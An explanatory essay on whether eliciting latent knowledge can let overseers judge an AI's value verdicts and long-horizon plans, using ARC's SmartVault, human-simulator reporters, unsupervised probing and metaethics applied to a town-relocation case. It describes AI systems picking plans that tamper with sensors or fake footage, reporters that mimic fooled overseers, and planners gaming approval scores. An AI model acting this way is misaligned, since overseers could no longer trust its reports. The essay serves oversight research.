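# Can latent-knowledge oversight judge values and long-term plans?

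## What is latent-knowledge oversight, and what must a model hold for it to work?

Latent-knowledge oversight is a family of proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. The overseer tries to get the system to report information it already has about that work, such as whether code has a flaw or a sensor reading is genuine. *Latent knowledge* here means information that a model has and uses internally but does not necessarily report. *Elicitation* means training the model, or reading its internal states, to bring that information out. The idea took its present shape in a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety, and its standard examples are matters of fact. Overseers of capable systems will also face value judgments, which are claims that something is good, bad, acceptable or better than an alternative,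 and long-horizon plans, whose important results arrive long after somebody has to approve them. It is much less clear that a model holds answers to these kinds of questions.

### When checking is as hard as doing

People mostly supervise AI by inspecting its outputs and approving or rejecting them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chat assistants, people rate outputs and training strengthens whatever they rate highly. This kind of supervision depends on checking an output being easier than producing it, which is often the case. Recognising a fact takes less effort than recalling it, and a finished sudoku takes a minute to verify. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes this asymmetry in the psychology of memory and in computer science, where the P versus NP problem is whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly.

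AI strains this arrangement by increasing the volume of work to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at one large software company and found that AI-assisted programming had increased the burden on code reviewers. Respondents who also used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up.

More reviewers might help when there is too much work to check, but not when checking takes as much expertise as doing the work. According to *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, oversight is easy only where a bounded check exists, such as substituting a solution back into an equation. The tasks for which people most want AI, including unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, tend to lack such a check, so the verifier must be nearly as competent as someone who could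 do the work. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check formal proofs by machine, solve this problem for mathematics that people can state formally. But many important tasks are hard to formalize, as *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out, and nobody knows how to express "this outcome is acceptable" in a form that a proof assistant can check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

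One response, scalable oversight, gives the human checker more help. An overseer might divide a task into pieces small enough to judge, or have AI systems debate each other before a human judge. These schemes still need some step that a person can evaluate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether they work on "fuzzy" research tasks, where it is hard to say exactly what counts as success. Latent-knowledge oversight instead tries to get access to what the model itself knows, since a model that can write the million lines has presumably had to represent a good deal about what they do.

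### The vault and its two reporters

The ARC report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem using an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The diamond's owner can watch through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI has two main parts. A *predictor* takes the camera's past footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. A search procedure considers many sequences and picks one whose forecast footage looks good to people, who don't need to understand the actions themselves.

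The search selects for good footage, and keeping the diamond safe is only one way to get it. An action sequence that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, or puts a false image in front of the lens, scores just as well. The owner could add cameras, including cameras that watch other cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but refuse to rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor, and because a world where people must keep buying sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system seems unstable to them.

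The predictor, however, has information that the owner lacks. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts footage of the diamond still in place. It could hardly do so without taking the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a *reporter*, an extra output stage that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

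The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases, which people can label correctly. This means letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is crude and visible, having people answer questions about what happened, and training the reporter on their answers. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly in hard cases, which people cannot label because they would be fooled. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

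Two quite different reporters would pass this training. Christiano and colleagues explain them by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's network might have a single variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have a separate variable for whatever occupies each point in space. The *direct translator* finds the point with the diamond in the predictor's network and sets the human's variable to match, which puts the model's own picture of the world into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the list of actions from that picture. It works out what a person who saw them would believe and gives that as its answer.

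Both reporters answer yes when the diamond is safe and looks safe, and no when a thief takes it in plain view. They give different answers only when the diamond is gone but the footage still shows it. The training data cannot include such a case with a correct label, because the labellers would get it wrong. The two reporters therefore score the same on easy questions. The human simulator can even score higher when labellers make mistakes, because it reproduces those mistakes and the direct translator does not.

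Christiano and colleagues consider a series of fixes and find a counterexample to each. One is to have the person who staged the tampering write the labels, since they know things an observer would miss. A reporter could still match those labels by simulating an unusually thorough human, and it would then fail on tampering that exploits physics no human knows. Another is to penalise complicated reporters, on the theory that simulating a person is more complex than translating what the predictor knows. But the simulator's size depends only on how complicated people are, whereas the translator may grow with the predictor, and past some size the penalty favours the simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

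Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this reasoning into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, engineers label code snippets as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to match the labels. The model may have learned to predict correctness or to predict what an engineer would say, and the two differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that does not favor any of several equally capable systems may produce a simulator of the evaluator even if all the training feedback is correct, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn, every fully capable system the method produces will be a simulator.

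The first of these results is weaker than the title suggests. It shows that the simulator *can* emerge, but does not estimate how often it would. It also does not cover methods that look inside a model or otherwise favour one kind of reporter over another. Experimenters have explored both gaps.

### Two experimental relatives

Weak-to-strong training tests how much capability a weak supervisor can draw out of a stronger model. Nobody can yet run that experiment with people supervising a vastly superior machine, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the person with a small model. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label fresh examples, and trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see the best it could do. Their measure is the fraction of the gap between the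 small model's accuracy and this ceiling that the large model closes under weak supervision. It is zero if the large model only matches its teacher and one if it reaches the ceiling. Any result above zero is weak-to-strong generalization, which they found widely, though it was weakest for reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score responses. They explain that the supervisor need not teach the task, only "elicit what the strong model already knows". *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical version, in which the weak labels draw out features that the strong model acquired in its original training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues also note that a future model will probably have a detailed picture of how people judge things, whereas their large models may have had no such picture of the small model's errors. Their models may therefore have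 been less prone to imitate their supervisor than future models will be.

Unsupervised elicitation does without the supervisor's labels and relies on structure in the model's own judgments or activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it works. The founding method is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It exploits a simple fact about truth: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The procedure takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It runs both versions through the model and records the activations. Because the two versions obviously differ in their last word, it subtracts the average activation of each group, to remove that difference. It then fits a *probe*, a small classifier that turns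 activations into a probability of being true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Fitting the probe means making the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. Giving everything a probability of one half would satisfy it, so the second term favours confident answers by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. The probe is trained without any correct answers, yet it answered ordinary test questions somewhat more accurately than prompting the models did. Later methods apply the idea to a model's judgments instead of its activations. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, for example, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that do not contradict each other.

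### Three conditions

All of these methods, including the reporter, can recover an answer only if the question has a definite answer, the model has computed it, and the method can distinguish it from everything else the model computes.

The question of whether the diamond is in the vault has a definite answer. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty depends on this kind of definiteness. They define an honest answer as the value that the system itself considers most probable for the variable in question, which assumes that the question picks out a variable and that the person and the system share it. They concede that it is hard to say what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model of the world. ARC kept to questions with an unambiguous right answer, and Burns, Ye and colleagues required a well-defined one. The confidence term in the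 formula above pushes the probe towards yes or no on every question, so its output may look the same whether or not the question has an answer.

A question can have a determinate answer that the model never worked out. The vault's predictor tracks the diamond because it cannot forecast the footage otherwise, and Christiano and colleagues build this idea into their informal tests for when a model "knows" a fact. The fact should bear on the task the model was trained to do, some feature of the model's computation should reliably vary with the fact, and that feature should be part of the reason the model does well. They offer these tests as strong signs of knowledge, not as a definition. There is evidence that language models often meet something like this standard on factual matters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are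 right, and that their internal states can indicate whether a claim is true even when the text is misleading. But a model may also construct an answer only when someone asks, without having held it beforehand. And the predictor needs no view on whether the diamond *ought* to be in the vault to forecast the footage.

Finally, even if the model holds a determinate answer, the method must find that answer and not another feature that gives the same results on every available test. This is the difficulty the human simulator poses. Which feature a method finds depends largely on *salience*, how prominent a concept is in a model and so how readily a method picks it up. Contrast-consistent search removes the most salient difference between its paired statements, the words "yes" and "no", and treats what it finds next as truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) objects that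 the next most salient feature may be something else. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, add that the usual test sets often contain nothing more salient than truth, which makes the methods look better than they are. Even when a probe has found the right feature, the method can't determine which end of it means "true", because the formula gives the same score with the answers reversed. Burns, Ye and colleagues scored their probes under both readings and kept the better one, which requires knowing the correct answers.

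Elicitation fails if any one of the conditions is unmet, and the remedy depends on which one. If the model never computed the answer, a better probe won't help. A more capable model might, but only if there is an answer to compute. The following sections test each condition for long-horizon plans and for value judgments, where the overseer wants a *verdict*, the answer to a question such as "is this outcome acceptable?"

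## What would a hidden answer to "is this good?" be an answer to?

Suppose a river town of four thousand people floods every few years, and its council asks an AI system for a remedy. The system proposes moving the whole town to a ridge eight kilometres away over twenty years. The council would buy out the houses street by street, open the new school early to encourage families to move, and leave the old churchyard where it is. The plan runs to thousands of pages of engineering, finance and law, and nobody on the council can check it.

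The council could put three questions to the system. "Will the new site flood?" is much like asking about the diamond in the vault. Once the council says how much water counts as a flood, and over what period, the answer is yes or no, and a system that designed the ridge's drains has presumably represented where the water would go. "Will the residents say they are content?" also has a definite answer, given a survey and a date. It reveals less than it seems to, because a relocated town can score well once the people who hated the move have left. "Is the plan good?" is harder to place. The system could design every drain and forecast every survey without taking a view on it, and it is not obvious what such a view would be about. ARC set ambiguous questions aside, and this one can mean at least four things:

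- the *present verdict*: what a particular person would say about the plan now, knowing what they know;
- the *considered verdict*: what people would say if they were informed and had thought it over;
- the *independent fact*: whether the plan is good whatever anyone thinks, supposing there is such a fact;
- the *model's preference*: whether the system itself favours the plan over the alternatives.

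The present verdict is clearly a fact about somebody's psychology, though it may shift with the wording of the question. Training a model on human writing and then on human ratings strongly favors computing such facts, and a reward model computes little else. On this reading, the correct reporter is the human simulator, which ARC was trying to avoid. The simulator has some merit, since the town belongs to its residents and it does not replace their opinion with a supposedly better one. But it is of little use for oversight, because the council can find out what it thinks without help, and the simulated council will miss any flaw hidden from the real one.

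Whether there is a fact about what the model prefers depends on the system, which may have stable preferences or may just favour whichever plan it saw last. A planner built like the vault's search procedure has something close to a preference, since it will have scored the relocation against rival plans. The right reporter for it is a direct translator that puts the score, and whatever raises it, into plain words. The council should want this report mainly as a warning, because the score might track the forecast survey or the contractor's profit. The council would not learn from it whether the plan is good. The system's preferences would be evidence of that if the council knew they were sound, but it is overseeing the system because it doesn't know that.

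### When a human simulator is the right reporter

On many philosophical accounts, whether something is good depends on how people would respond to it. Funniness is the easy case. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, takes a thing to be funny if and only if it is disposed to amuse us when we pay proper attention. A reporter that answered "is this joke funny?" by looking for something deeper than human amusement would be mistaken. If goodness works the same way, the correct reporter for "is the plan good?" works out how people would respond to the plan, which makes it a kind of human simulator.

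It is not the simulator from the vault, however. Write *V*(*x*) for the judgment that a certain person, in certain conditions, would make of a state of affairs *x*. The vault's simulator in effect computes

*V*(what the footage shows),

whereas a response-dependent account of goodness calls for

*V*(what is really happening).

Suppose the system knows that an old tannery poisoned the soil on the ridge, while the brochure shows vegetable gardens. A simulated resident who sees only the brochure approves of the plan, and one who hears about the soil does not. To get the second answer, the system has to describe the contamination in terms a person can understand, which is the direct translator's job. A reporter for the considered verdict therefore needs a translator to supply the facts and a simulator to supply the response.

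ARC's description of the problem fits this division. Christiano and colleagues want the model to report off-camera facts that "would change our evaluation of the predicted future if we learned them", which leaves the evaluation to people. On this reading, eliciting latent knowledge remains necessary for value judgments but is not sufficient.

The other half requires choosing whose response counts and under what conditions, a choice nobody had to make about the diamond. Training on easy cases does not determine that choice. Nearly everyone agrees that the town should not move onto a landfill, so labels for such plans fit a simulator of the council, the tenants, the landowners, or the council after a year of public hearings. These simulators would give different answers about the ridge. The training data now fails to distinguish many reporters instead of two, and most are not mistaken, since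 each correctly reports what some group would say.

A model also probably hasn't already computed the considered verdict. Human writing contains many people's actual opinions, but very few from people who knew everything relevant about a twenty-year plan and had time to reflect on it, because hardly any such people exist. A model could extrapolate to what they would say, but it would probably do so only when asked.

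### Which people, and under what conditions?

The most demanding answer comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth. According to his 1952 definition, quoted in Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, applying an ethical term such as "good" to something means saying that any *ideal observer* would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. This observer knows all the non-ethical facts and perceives everything. Firth accepted that a plausible description of this observer "will be a partial description of God".

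This view has two advantages for the council. A misleading brochure wouldn't fool an ideal observer. The standard is also the same for everyone, so when one resident calls the plan good and another calls it bad, they contradict each other instead of each describing a private taste. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory because it allows for this kind of disagreement.

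The standard objection is that people cannot begin to anticipate an ideal observer's reactions, because they do not know the subtle and long-term effects that the observer would take into account. In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall (2006) quotes Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's version of this objection and replies that people can predict a reaction without sharing the standpoint it comes from, just as they can learn to predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. Moral judges need only be reliable, and Kawall thinks that knowledgeable people of good character usually are.

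The reply is persuasive for ordinary cases, and it supports asking an AI at all, since a system that forecasts more consequences than people can would come closer to having the observer's information. But Kawall allows that people will lack crucial facts in some complex situations, and moving a town is surely one of them. The bat comparison also leaves out that people learn to predict bats by watching them and correcting their own errors, which no one can do with an ideal observer. Evidence that the system predicts an ideal observer correctly would have to come from cases where people already trust their own verdicts.

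Ben-Moshe worries instead that Firth's observer is so remote from human sensibilities that it is unclear why its reactions should bind anyone. Ben-Moshe's remedy draws on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a standpoint that people build by seeing themselves through others' eyes and correcting for ignorance and self-interest. In the first stage, a *societal* spectator applies a community's own standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts. In the second, a *universal* spectator considers everyone an action affects, including people the community does not regard as relevant, and its verdicts limit what the societal spectator may approve. In the flood-plain case, the societal spectator might give great weight to living within sight of the river because this town does, though another might not. The universal spectator would object if the plan moved the rich to the ridge and left the seasonal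 workers' camp on the flood plain.

Ideal observers might agree only about some things, a possibility Ben-Moshe credits to Thomas Carson. Their verdicts also depend on the traits a theorist gives them. Campbell (2018), in a dissertation on the same family of theories, makes the observer informed, rational and benevolent. A benevolent observer might put the lives saved from flooding well ahead of attachment to an old street, while one who is only informed and consistent might not. Choosing the observer's traits is itself a value judgment, and a theorist can't avoid it by stipulating "whatever conditions lead people to the right verdict" because, as Ben-Moshe points out, that would make the account circular.

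"Roughly, values are what we are disposed to value", David Lewis writes in his summary of *Dispositional theories of value*, an essay first published in 1989. The more precise version adds "under ideal conditions". For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. López de Sa's example is a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to be rid of that want, and who therefore does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. A resident would have to imagine vividly what life on the ridge, and life without the river, would be like.

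Lewis asked who "we" are, and López de Sa answers that "we" are everybody who is disposed to value just as the speaker is. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, observes that if few people share the speaker's dispositions, someone talking of what is valuable may, in the extreme case, be speaking only for himself. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats this failure to converge as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. If the farmer and the schoolteacher each ask the system "is the plan good?", the correct answer may differ between them, so a faithful reporter would need to know who is asking.

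Reflection might bring the farmer and the schoolteacher to agree. That depends on whether reasoning can correct what people want for its own sake, as well as their mistakes about how to get it. The philosopher Michael Smith once thought he could explain how reasoning does this, but in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he calls that explanation wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. An overseer who relies on the considered verdict is assuming that reasoning can correct such wants, which is still unsettled.

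Lewis's theory identifies values, such as safety or a home by the water, but Nolan notes that Lewis declined to say how to balance them. This matters for plans because a perfect simulator of Lewisian valuers could list what the relocation serves and what it damages and still not judge the relocation as a whole.

López de Sa distinguishes a *rigid* reading, on which good things are those that we, as we actually are, would value, from a *flexible* one, on which the standard shifts with our dispositions. If people's dispositions changed so that a lie they now value on reflection no longer appealed to them, the lie would not be good on the flexible reading, and López de Sa accepts this. Lewis denied that his own theory quite implied such things, but conceded that "it comes too close for comfort".

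For a twenty-year plan, it matters in practice whose responses the simulator uses. After two decades on the ridge, residents may not miss the river. If the simulator uses their responses, a planner can improve its score by changing the people who will judge its plan. If it uses the responses of today's residents, they judge a town where mostly other people will live. The council can avoid predicting the later residents' verdict by leaving part of the decision to them, but it must still decide now whether to start building.

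### Values that depend on someone's picture of the world

The translator's job has been easier so far because floods and poisoned soil exist whatever anyone thinks of them. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that much of what people value is harder to translate. Wentworth models a person as maximizing expected utility, where utility is a function of *latent variables* in the person's own model of the world, such as trees or other people's happiness, which the person infers and never observes directly. People want the variables themselves to come out well, not just their estimates of them. Wentworth, for example, would not be satisfied to *think* that strangers are happy if they are not.

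Ignoring this difference repeats the vault's failure. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world lower when they see mass graves, which they mostly see in news reports. The AI learns that people prefer mass killings to go unreported.

But if the variables exist only in a person's model, it may be unclear what would satisfy them. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI uses the person's model, it will be wrong about the world, and if it uses its own, the happiness of ghosts is undefined. Suppose an old resident of the flood plain objects that the move would abandon the dead in the churchyard. A direct translator can report whether anybody will visit and tend the graves, but the system's model may contain nothing that corresponds to the dead being abandoned,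 which would leave nothing to translate.

Wentworth does not think every case is like this. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a completely different model of the world could spot it, because examining one tree helps predict others. Flooding, illness and debt should translate in the same way. "Community" might translate in part, through who visits whom and who helps whom. ARC has said that the core difficulty in its first technical report is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, so part of this problem already affects questions of fact. The problem is worse for value judgments, because people's values may depend on concepts that don't help with prediction.

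An advocate of the considered verdict can fairly reply that people who learn there are no ghosts usually adjust what they care about, and that a reporter could predict the adjustment. This works when the person's values already indicate how to revise them. After reflection, the churchyard resident might settle for a well-kept memorial or might insist that the objection was never about upkeep. But if the outcome depends on which priest or grandchild the resident talks to first, there is no single adjustment to predict.

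Behaviour will not settle the question either, because a person's choices cannot show how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect, as Wentworth points out. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting the rest of somebody's values from a limited sample. It proposes using the structure of human values to solve the problem, since some values can be inferred from others. Someone who wants to live near the river because of the fishing, for example, would probably accept a ridge with a good lake. This could fill many gaps, but not where a person values something for its own sake.

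### If goodness does not depend on anyone's response

Strong moral realists, such as David Brink, hold that moral facts are independent of what anyone believes to be right. On this view, there is a fact about whether the plan is good, the correct reporter is a direct translator, and every human simulator could be wrong at once. Past moral errors provide much of the support for this view. Ben-Moshe notes that a slaveholding society's spectators would not count slaves among the people whose interests matter. Labels from such a society would carry that error throughout the training data, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that a fully capable system trained on them would simulate the labellers.

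It is less clear that a model would have computed this independent fact. The vault's footage depends on the diamond, but there may be nothing a model has to predict that depends on goodness. López de Sa, drawing on an argument by Mark Johnston, thinks that we explain people's general tendency to laugh at certain things by features other than their being funny, such as a joke's making us expect a link between ideas we know are unconnected. He says the same of value in general. If that is right, a model could forecast every vote on the relocation from costs, risks and attachments, and would gain nothing by adding a variable for whether the move is good.

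Realists can deny this, and López de Sa admits to relying on intuitions that a committed realist will not share. Nicholas Sturgeon has defended moral explanations, such as explaining an atrocity by the depravity of the person who ordered it. If moral facts explain events, a good enough predictor has a reason to track them. Realists also generally hold that moral facts depend on ordinary facts, which the model does have. But this second reply shows only that the model has the premises. It might derive the answer from them if asked, but that would be moral reasoning, open to all the usual doubts, and not the recovery of something the model already knew.

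A realist can still use the two-part reporter. Ben-Moshe distinguishes the view that informed responses *constitute* rightness from the view that they are *evidence* of it, and a realist can accept them as evidence. The difference matters when a system searches for plans that will win approval. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up post, warns that even a perfect model of human judgment leaves a gap between options that look good to people and options that are good. If the relocation system tests a hundred thousand plans on its simulated residents, the top plan may win because of a quirk in how they judge. A realist can call that an error, but someone who thinks responses constitute goodness has to say that the conditions were not ideal and explain what was wrong with them without appealing to the bad result.

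Expressivists deny that a moral judgment is a belief. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) includes Smith's account of why. Three claims seem plausible: moral judgments express beliefs, they are necessarily connected with motivation, and motivation requires desire. But beliefs and desires are separate, so it is hard to see how a belief could guarantee a desire. Expressivists resolve the conflict by giving up the first claim. On this view, to call the plan good is to voice an attitude towards it or to recommend it, and a model would hold no belief about the plan's goodness for a translator to find. The nearest things to report would be the model's own preference and its knowledge of other people's attitudes.

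This clashes with how people talk. *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism* attributes the decline of the early versions partly to their denial that there are moral judgments, which contradicted ordinary meaning. Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism is the most developed response. It tries to explain how sentences that express attitudes can still appear in conditionals, and how people can be more or less justified in using them. A council member can argue that if the plan splits up families then it isn't good, and can expect the system's answers to be consistent with that inference. A consistent system would give the council a coherent stance, which the council might or might not share.

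Smith discusses Philippa Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette. Someone can recognise the rule that a letter written in the third person calls for a reply in the third person, and have no wish to follow it. In Smith's terms, they recognise the norm without embracing it. Similarly, a model could know precisely what the townspeople count as good and have no inclination towards it. An expressivist would say that such a model makes no moral judgments. That may not matter for the council's reporter, since the residents can supply the attitude themselves.

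### When neither plan is better

Suppose the council could instead stay put, build a levee and raise the houses on stilts. Some residents study both plans for months and conclude that neither is better. The plans may still not be equally good, as Ruth Chang's small improvement argument shows. *Parity of Value* (2007) presents the argument by comparing Mozart and Michelangelo, but it also applies here. Suppose the relocation plan now includes a free bus from the ridge to the old riverside. The bus makes relocation better than it was, so if the two original plans had been equally good, relocation with the bus would be better than the levee. But the residents still do not think it is. So relocation is neither better than the levee, nor worse, nor equal to it.

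In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that options like these can be comparable without one being better or the two being equally good. Chang calls this fourth relation being *on a par*. A hopeless levee plan, such as a metre of sandbags, is clearly worse than relocation and therefore comparable with it. Suppose we improve that plan in tiny steps, each in a single respect, until it becomes the real levee plan. If no such step can make comparable plans incomparable, the real plan is comparable with relocation too.

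This looks like the old puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain seems to turn a few grains into a heap. Elson (2014) makes that objection in *Heaps and Chains*, and *Parity and Comparability* also questions this step. *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* adds that Chang's positive account of parity is sketchy. John Broome explains the same cases by vagueness, so that it is indeterminate which of the ordinary relations holds. The small improvement argument is more secure, and most of the rival explanations accept the pattern it describes. Lewis, for one, thought that values conflict, so that "even God could not pursue some without betraying others" (quoted in Nolan).

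The correct report depends on which of these positions is right. If the plans are on a par, there is a definite answer, but it is neither "relocate" nor "stay". If the comparison is vague, a reporter that names a better plan is wrong, no matter how much information the model has. A reporter can correctly name a better plan only if the residents simply don't know which one is better.

Some elicitation methods cannot give the first two answers. Suppose an experimenter applies contrast-consistent search to the pair "relocation is better" and "the levee is better". If the plans are on a par, both statements are false, and an accurate probe should give each a probability of zero. The formula, in which lower scores are better, gives that result (0 + 0 − 1)² + 0² = 1. A probe that gives each statement a probability of one half scores 0.25, and one that confidently picks either plan scores 0. The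 correct answer therefore gets the worst score of the three. Pairing "relocation is better" with "relocation is not better" fixes this for parity, because exactly one of those statements is true. It doesn't fix it for vagueness, where neither is determinately true and the formula still favours a confident choice. Reward models have a similar difficulty when their training labels record which of two options a person picked and do not allow "neither".

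Even if relocation and the levee are on a par, both can be clearly better than leaving the town to flood, and relocating the town onto poisoned soil can be clearly worse than either. So there can be a definite answer about whether a plan is acceptable even when there is none about which acceptable plan is best.

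## What did the narrow formulation leave out?

In designing latent-knowledge oversight, Christiano and colleagues deliberately set aside the question the council most wants answered. They limit themselves to *narrow elicitation*, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. "Will the new site flood?" qualifies. A question does not qualify if its answer depends on how a word is defined, or if it needs a concept the person asking does not have. *Ambitious elicitation* would cover those questions too, and would also tell people when something they would disapprove of was influencing their decisions. Christiano and colleagues think their own methods probably could not do this.

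The restriction has a practical reason. The research proceeds by finding cases where a training method unambiguously does the wrong thing, and that is difficult when nobody can say what the right thing would be. The narrow formulation therefore leaves out the complexity and incoherence of human values, along with the problem of designing a philosophically competent reasoner. The Alignment Research Center kept the same limits when it offered prizes for new methods in early 2022, asking for ways to get honest answers to "straightforward" questions. It received 197 proposals.

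Even within these limits, a reporter does not have to describe everything that happens. Suppose people look at a predicted future and see healthy humans going about their lives. Their simple explanation is that the AI kept everyone safe and ordinary cameras recorded the result. But the same footage could also come from a camera pointed at a moving picture, from automata, or from humans whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. The reporter only has to distinguish the simple explanation from the others. If someone has kidnapped a man and replaced him with a double, Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance" as the explanation for the resemblance, as long as the model does not report that the double is the same man.

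### An answer that nobody can fault

Christiano and colleagues count a method as successful if the trained model runs about as fast as a model without a reporter, does its original task about as well, and never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

The last condition works well for the diamond. A predictor that tracks the theft knows that "no" is a better answer than "yes, it is on the pedestal", so a reporter that says yes fails. But suppose the council's system has worked out the drains, the soil and the likely survey results, but has never computed whether the relocation is good. Then it doesn't know whether "yes" or "no" is the better answer, so both pass, and the council cannot tell from a "yes" whether the system has evaluated the relocation at all.

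The test would be somewhat useful if the system had worked out that the residents would still disagree after long reflection. A flat "yes" might then be a worse answer than "people would remain divided", and the system would know it. But that knowledge would be about the residents, so the council might as well ask about them directly.

A similar gap appears in training. To avoid rewarding a reporter for copying arbitrary human choices in the labels, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with an alternative and penalising it only if a person is confident that it is worse. Labellers would confidently reject "yes, the plan is good" for a town on a landfill. They would not be confident either way about the ridge, so training would penalise neither answer. The reporter's answer about the ridge would then depend on how it generalised from the landfill.

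### Seven signs that a model knows

The success condition relies on the word "know", which Christiano and colleagues judge by seven informal signs. None of them is necessary for knowledge, so a question that lacks several might still be one the model could answer. But without them it is hard to show that a bad answer was a failure to report something. Here is how "is this plan good?" fares on each:

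1. *The question is unambiguously about something in the world, both now and in the relevant training examples.* It fails, because "good" has four possible readings and an easy example such as the landfill does not separate them.
2. *The rival answers are far apart compared with the uncertainty and the vagueness of the terms.* This holds for a town on poisoned soil. It does not hold for a close choice between the ridge and the levee.
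3. *The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand.* A flood leaves water in cellars. A plan's goodness is harder to separate from the dry houses and settled families that make it good. If "good" means "what residents would approve of", the effects are votes and complaints, and the condition holds.
4. *The AI understands how people use the words, and would answer correctly where people can judge for themselves.* A system trained on a great deal of human writing should pass, since it can predict what people will call good even in invented cases. A human simulator would pass as well.
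5. *The thing matters to the task the model was trained on, so that the best output would have been very different if the thing had been different.* For a forecasting system, this is hard even to state, since nobody can suppose that the plan is bad while the costs, drains and attachments all stay as they are.
6. *Some feature of the model's computation reliably varies with the thing, and the model does better because of it.* Whether such a feature exists is a matter for experiment. Finding one that follows human approval would not be enough, because "reliably" has to include cases where people approve of something bad, and those are the cases nobody can label.
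7. *On this particular input, that same feature earns the model a better score than it would get if the other answer were right.* The system's forecasts of floods and surveys would score the same whichever verdict on the plan was correct.

The question's clearest failures are that it doesn't refer to anything definite and that its answer doesn't matter to the model's task. The council could fix both by asking something more definite, such as "would most of today's residents approve after reading the full soil and drainage studies?" The answer would be of some use to a system that has to forecast votes. But by asking this, the council would already have chosen whose verdict counts and under what conditions.

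A plan can also remove these signs for plain facts. *Is ELK enough?*, whose title abbreviates "eliciting latent knowledge", considers a plan that tampers undetectably with every sensor and feeds them the data they would have recorded if nobody had done anything. Under such a plan, tracking the diamond may not help a predictor forecast sensor readings. Some reasonable designs would answer that the diamond is in the vault regardless of where it is. A reporter could then convey exactly what the predictor represents and still be wrong, because the plan has made the diamond's location irrelevant to the predictor's forecasts. An overseer judging a long plan therefore can't assume that the system keeps track of the plan's side effects, especially those that no instrument will ever record.

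### What a formal definition adds

Friedl and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to formalize the requirement that a question refer to something definite. These diagrams are networks of variables linked by cause and effect, in which one special kind of node represents an agent's decisions and another represents the reward it is trained to earn. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

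The first example from Friedl and colleagues is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers would also like to ask whether the sun was shining, which affects the measurements but is not among them. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but not to the reward, because feedback can depend only on what the evaluator observes. In the version with an explicit evaluator, an answer earns 1 if it matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, which they call overly optimistic.

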